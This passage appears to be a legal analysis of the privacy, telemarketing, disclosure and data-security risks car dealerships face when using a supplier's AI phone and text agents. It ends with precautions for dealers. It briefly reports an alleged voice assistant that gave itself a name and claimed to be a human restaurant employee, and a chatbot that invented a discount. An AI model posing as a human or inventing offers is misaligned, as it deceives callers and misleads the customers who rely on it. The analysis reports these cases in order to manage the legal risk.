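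The order also relies on an earlier case against Amazon's call-centre service, in which the plaintiff quoted service terms that let Amazon use calls to develop its AI. But both rulings came at an early stage, when judges must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true. Taylor's case will not end in a final ruling either, because ConverseNow agreed to settle in June 2026, according to MLex's *ConverseNow settles proposed privacy class action in US over AI agents* (2026).

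Software that monitors calls between two people faces the same problem. In November 2025 another California court allowed a claim against Invoca, whose software records customers' calls and turns them into searchable transcripts and reports. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) reports that the alleged features included sentiment detection. Numa's Call Intelligence Agent and LiveCSI do similar work.

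### What Numa's own terms would mean in court

Numa's terms make the capability test easy to meet because they let Numa use calls to improve its AI. Even the stricter extension test might not protect Numa, since the terms describe a service that "includes training our AI model", which is actual use of the data, not just a right to use it. Numa could reply that the training benefits the dealers who pay for the service, but ConverseNow's calls also helped improve the service for its restaurants.

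Callers can learn less about the recordings from Numa's privacy policy than dealers can from its terms. The policy covers recording and transcribing voicemails and collecting "information related to your telephone calls", but it doesn't expressly mention recording live conversations. Numa says in the policy that it uses personal information to "improve our Services", but doesn't mention training AI. The policy's examples are still a restaurant and a hardware store.

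Dealers can't rely on the usual recorded warning to close that gap. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a California case over an agent that answered a Chipotle restaurant's phone. The caller heard that the call "will be recorded", but she argues that this didn't tell her a separate AI company would use her words for itself. She also quotes SoundHound's privacy policy against it. Farley and Saladrigas warn that plaintiffs' lawyers search suppliers' marketing for similar evidence and use published customer lists to find more defendants. Numa advertises that it "captures every call and text" and names many dealers in its case studies.

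The dealership may also be liable, even though it is a party to the call. Section 631 also covers anyone who "aids, agrees with, employs, or conspires with" an unlawful listener, and section 632 can apply to a participant who records without consent. Numa's AI handled about 16,500 calls per dealership in 2024. At $5,000 per call, a year of those calls at one California store could in theory come to $82.5 million. Class actions usually settle for a small fraction of the maximum, but the size of the claim gives a dealer a strong reason to settle.

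### Defences that have worked

Suppliers have won some of these cases. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, a patient sued over RingCentral's AI, which transcribed calls to dental clinics. A federal judge in Illinois dismissed the claim in January 2026 because federal law exempts communications providers acting in the ordinary course of business, and transcription was central to what RingCentral sold. The patient had brought no claim under state law. Numa could use this defence against a federal claim, but it would have to persuade a judge that training its model is also part of the service.

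In a case about a chatbot on Prudential's website, a judge ruled for the defence because the supplier's staff could read the messages only later. Section 631 applies only if someone reads the messages in transit, Crowell & Moring explains. That argument would not help Numa's Voice AI much, since the software has to process callers' words during the call to answer them. It works better for LiveCSI when the software analyses calls that have already ended. But section 632 has no in-transit requirement, so the dealership would still need consent to record the call.

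Federal courts also require a plaintiff to show concrete harm. In July 2026 a court dismissed *Thele v. Google* because the users alleged what Gemini could do with their emails but did not show that it had read any, according to Inside Class Actions. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* argues that a similar appeals court ruling, *Popa v. Microsoft*, could end pending cases that rely on the capability test. That seems too strong a claim for phone agents, because a caller like Taylor can point to the name and card number she gave the software. The judge in *Lisota* also accepted secret listening as a real injury before dismissing the case on other grounds. Plaintiffs can also file in state court, as Thompson did, where the rules on harm can be looser.

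California's SB 690 leaves claims over recorded phone calls unchanged. The first version of the bill would have ended private lawsuits over wiretapping and recording for a "commercial business purpose". The version that passed applies only to section 638.51, a separate provision that plaintiffs use against website tracking, according to Fenwick. Law360's *Calif. Gov. Pushes For More In Signing Bill Limiting CIPA Suits* reported that the governor signed the bill and asked for more limits on website-tracking suits.

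### Calling and texting customers

Different rules apply when the dealership contacts the customer. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) restricts two kinds of contact that matter here:

- Calls with an artificial or recorded voice need the customer's prior consent. One unlawful call is enough for a lawsuit, and the customer can claim $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly.
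- Marketing calls to numbers on the national do-not-call registry are unlawful unless an exception applies. The customer can sue after receiving more than one in twelve months, for up to $500 each, or three times that for a knowing violation.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes the detailed rules, confirmed in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The rule applies to calls a business makes, so it doesn't affect an agent that only answers the phone.

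In June 2025, however, the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that a district court must interpret the TCPA for itself, giving the FCC's reading "appropriate respect" rather than having to accept it. A dealer could now argue in court that the FCC was wrong about AI voices, but the argument would be weak because a synthesised voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word.

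One of the first courts to apply *McLaughlin* to a car dealership agreed with the FCC. Devin Rabbitt received marketing texts from Arlington Acura in Illinois after putting her number on the do-not-call registry. The dealership argued that a text isn't a "telephone call" and that the registry protects only landlines. In its *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois examined the law independently and rejected both arguments, so the case could continue.

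Other judges have ruled in favor of businesses. A Georgia court dismissed a do-not-call suit against 1-800-Flowers in February 2026. A Maryland court rejected the FCC's rule that marketing calls need written consent and held that ordinary prior consent was enough, according to the March–April issue of *TCPA Tracker* (2026). A dealership that calls customers in several states can't safely rely on the most lenient ruling.

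Texts avoid the artificial-voice rule. In January 2026 a federal appeals court held in *Howard v. Republican National Committee* that a political text was a "call", but that the video attached to it didn't make it an artificial-voice call because the recipient had to press play (*TCPA Tracker*, January–February 2026).

### A brake reminder sent after "STOP"

Suppose a customer whose number is on the do-not-call registry replies "STOP" to a dealership's marketing text in March. Numa adds her to its opt-out list, but nobody updates her record in the DMS, which still lists her as willing to receive texts.

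In May she comes in for an oil change and declines $450 of brake work. The advisor updates her record, and the DMS sends it to Numa. Under Numa's terms, the service then follows "the opt-in indicator" in the updated record, even though she has opted out. She gets a reminder about her brakes two days later and another two weeks after that.

An invitation to buy a repair is marketing. The oil change would normally let the dealership contact her for 18 months despite the registry, but under FCC rules her request to stop ends that exception even if she remains a customer. She can claim up to $1,000 for the two texts, or $3,000 if the dealership knew she had opted out, while the brake job would have brought in about $220 in gross profit.

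The same fault is likely to affect other customers. If 10 of a store's 200 declined jobs each month involve customers with outdated records, and each customer gets two texts, the monthly exposure is $10,000. That is more than twice the $4,400 in gross profit that the reminders might bring in under the more cautious earlier estimate.

If an AI voice phoned her instead, the first call could be enough for a claim, whether or not her number was on the registry. Her past purchases would not replace consent. Customers who give a number so the shop can tell them their car is ready have agreed to that kind of message, but not clearly to a sales call from software. A reminder about a free recall repair is easier to defend, as long as it doesn't also advertise new tyres.

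Numa's terms make the dealer responsible for identifying which messages are marketing and for obtaining and storing consent. Numa also promises not to reclassify a campaign without the dealer's written permission, so if an employee labels a sales campaign as informational, the software will not correct it.

### Admitting that the caller is talking to software

No general federal law makes a business tell callers that they have reached an AI agent, but some states regulate disclosure. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot online to mislead someone into thinking it is human in order to make a sale. It was written for websites and apps, so it fits a chat agent better than a phone agent. Utah requires businesses to disclose that they are using AI if the customer clearly asks. A 2025 Maine law requires disclosure when a reasonable consumer might think they were dealing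 with a person.

Taylor alleged that ConverseNow's assistant gave itself a name and claimed to be a restaurant employee. A dealership that let its agent do the same would invite complaints under these laws and make a recording claim harder to defend against. The simplest policy is to have the agent identify itself as AI at the start of every call, whichever state the caller is in.

### Protecting customers' financial data

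Federal law treats most dealerships as financial institutions because they arrange loans or leases. The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule therefore requires them to run a written security programme with a qualified person in charge. Its requirements include encryption and multi-factor authentication, though businesses that hold data on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from some provisions. Since May 2024, dealers have also had to report a breach of unencrypted data on 500 or more customers to the FTC within 30 days.

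A dealer keeps these duties when it hires a software supplier. It has to choose suppliers that can protect the data, put security requirements in the contract and check on the suppliers periodically. Numa promises safeguards suitable for customers' financial information. It will also complete a security questionnaire once a year if the dealer asks, and the dealer could use the answers as part of its check.

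The amount of data at risk depends on which products the store uses. An agent that books oil changes can work without customers' loan data, but Opportunities, which identifies owners who might trade in their cars, needs loan balances and lease dates. At stores on a Reynolds system, the dealer also authorises Reynolds and Numa to share customers' non-public personal information with each other to provide the service.

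### What changes in Canada

Canadian dealers face the same risk from wrong statements, as *Moffatt* shows. PulseAugur's unverified, machine-written summary, *Canadian court holds dealership liable for AI chatbot misinformation*, describes a ruling against a BMW dealership over a $1,000 discount that its chatbot invented. The summary does not name the court or the case.

Canada's criminal law permits recording a call with one participant's consent, but federal privacy law generally requires a business to tell callers that it is recording and why. Canada's anti-spam law, CASL, requires consent for marketing texts and emails, and a purchase can count as implied consent for two years. Each message must identify the sender and offer a way to unsubscribe, and penalties for companies can reach C$10 million. Separate telemarketing rules require express consent for automated marketing calls. Numa's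 terms require dealers to comply with CASL and to cover Numa's losses if they don't.

### Who pays under the contract?

Numa and a dealer can use their contract to decide which of them bears the cost of a customer's lawsuit, through promises to indemnify (cover the other's losses), but the customer can still sue either company. Numa's standard terms divide the main risks as follows.

| What goes wrong | Who bears the cost under Numa's terms |
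|---|---|
| The agent gives a customer wrong information | Mostly the dealer, because Numa doesn't guarantee accuracy |
| Nobody obtains valid consent to record a call | The dealer, who also indemnifies Numa |
| A marketing text goes to someone who opted out | The dealer, who also indemnifies Numa |
| Numa breaks the agreement and exposes personal data | Numa indemnifies the dealer |
| The software infringes someone's patent | Numa indemnifies the dealer |

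The second row is the hardest on dealers. If a California caller sues Numa for training its AI on her call without consent, Numa could ask the dealership to pay for Numa's defence, even though Numa owns the resulting model. The terms require the dealer to cover claims over missing consent and any "alleged or actual violation" of privacy rights, which would weaken the objection that the dealer doesn't control how Numa trains its AI.

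Numa also caps its total liability at $20,000 or the previous twelve months' fees, whichever is greater. A store paying $1,100 a month could recover at most $20,000, and one paying $2,800 a month at most $33,600. The cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Numa agrees to carry cybersecurity insurance of at least $5 million per claim, so a dealer has good grounds to ask for a higher cap on data breaches.

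Numa's rivals protect themselves in similar ways. Toma makes its customers solely responsible for losses from unlawful messages, and DealSmart AI, which also serves dealerships, disclaims responsibility for their "inventory, offers, or transactions". Switching suppliers is therefore unlikely to remove these risks, but a dealer can reduce them.

| Risk | Precaution |
|---|---|
| Wrong price or availability | Let the agent quote only figures from live records, and have an employee confirm any discount or trade-in value in writing |
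| Unsafe advice about a fault | Send every question about whether a car is safe to drive to a person |
| Recording without consent | Name the AI supplier in the greeting, mention recording and AI training, and offer another way to reach the store |
| Supplier's use of recordings | Negotiate an end to training on the store's calls, or make Numa cover claims that arise from it |
| Unlawful texts and calls | Store proof of consent, and make sure a DMS update can't cancel an opt-out |
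| Data breach | Give each product only the records it needs, and request the security questionnaire every year |

A contractual ban on training is the most useful of these changes in California, but it may not satisfy the capability test if Numa's software could still use the recordings. The ban should therefore come with technical limits on Numa's access, and the greeting should still ask for consent.
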